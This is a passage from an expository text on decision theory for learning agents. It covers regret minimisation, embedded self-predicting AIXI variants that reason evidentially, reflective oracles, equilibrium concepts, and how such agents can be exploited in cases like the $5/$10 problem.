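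Oesterheld and colleagues also reject minimising regret, another common standard for learners. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best available action would have earned. Let *p* again be the agent's probability of taking one box. In a version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box earns 0.25 + *p*/2, and taking both earns *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because taking both would have earned 1. An agent that always takes both has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret loses the agent two thirds of what it could have earned.

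Their theory gives no protection from traps. The agent tries to maximise only its present reward and ignores how its choices affect later decisions. It might test a hypothesis that recommends something irreversible, and its guarantee would then cover only the options that remained.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) adapt AIXI, the ideal learner that could not be part of any environment it considered. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that contain it, and predicts both its own actions and its observations. They build on a variant of AIXI by Catt and others (2023) that also predicts its own actions but remains separate from its environment. They also draw on research, including Wyeth and others (2025), that lets AIXI consider environments containing other agents like itself.

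For such an agent, its own action is evidence about what similar agents will do, so it reasons as EDT recommends. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma that Soares and Fallenstein used, where mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Let *c* be its probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is:

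edt(cooperate) = c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

edt(defect) = c × 1 + (1 − c) × 3 = 3 − 2c

The agent cooperates if *c* is above three quarters, whereas under CDT it would defect whatever the value of *c*. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that gives simpler universes a higher probability should expect some similarity from the start, because a universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

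Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent gives positive probability to the universe it is in. This is hard to arrange, because that universe contains the agent and all its predictions. They manage it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device of the same general kind as Taylor's. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities. When several such agents interact, they approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the others' choices.

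Learning doesn't always lead to this kind of equilibrium. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* also uses reflective oracles, but its agents don't treat their own actions as evidence. They use Thompson sampling: they pick an environment at random according to their current credences and act for a while as if it were the real one. These agents approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only its own policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect.

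If a self-predicting agent never takes some action, the probability it assigns to that action will tend towards zero as its predictions improve. The probability need not reach zero in finite time, because the agent began by considering every computable universe, including those where it acts differently. Its conditional expectations are therefore defined, but for actions it never takes they depend on its initial beliefs. An agent that always takes the $5 could go on believing that the $10 is worthless, and its policy would still be optimal given its beliefs. Someone could therefore exploit the agent by offering to swap the bills, even after it has converged to a subjective equilibrium.

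Because the agent reasons evidentially, it would decline the Adversarial Offer, and Demski's bookie would have no difference between expectations to exploit. But it would pay the researcher who writes to the trading system about a possible scandal. It would not learn from experience to stop, because a scandal would follow whenever it refused and never when it paid.
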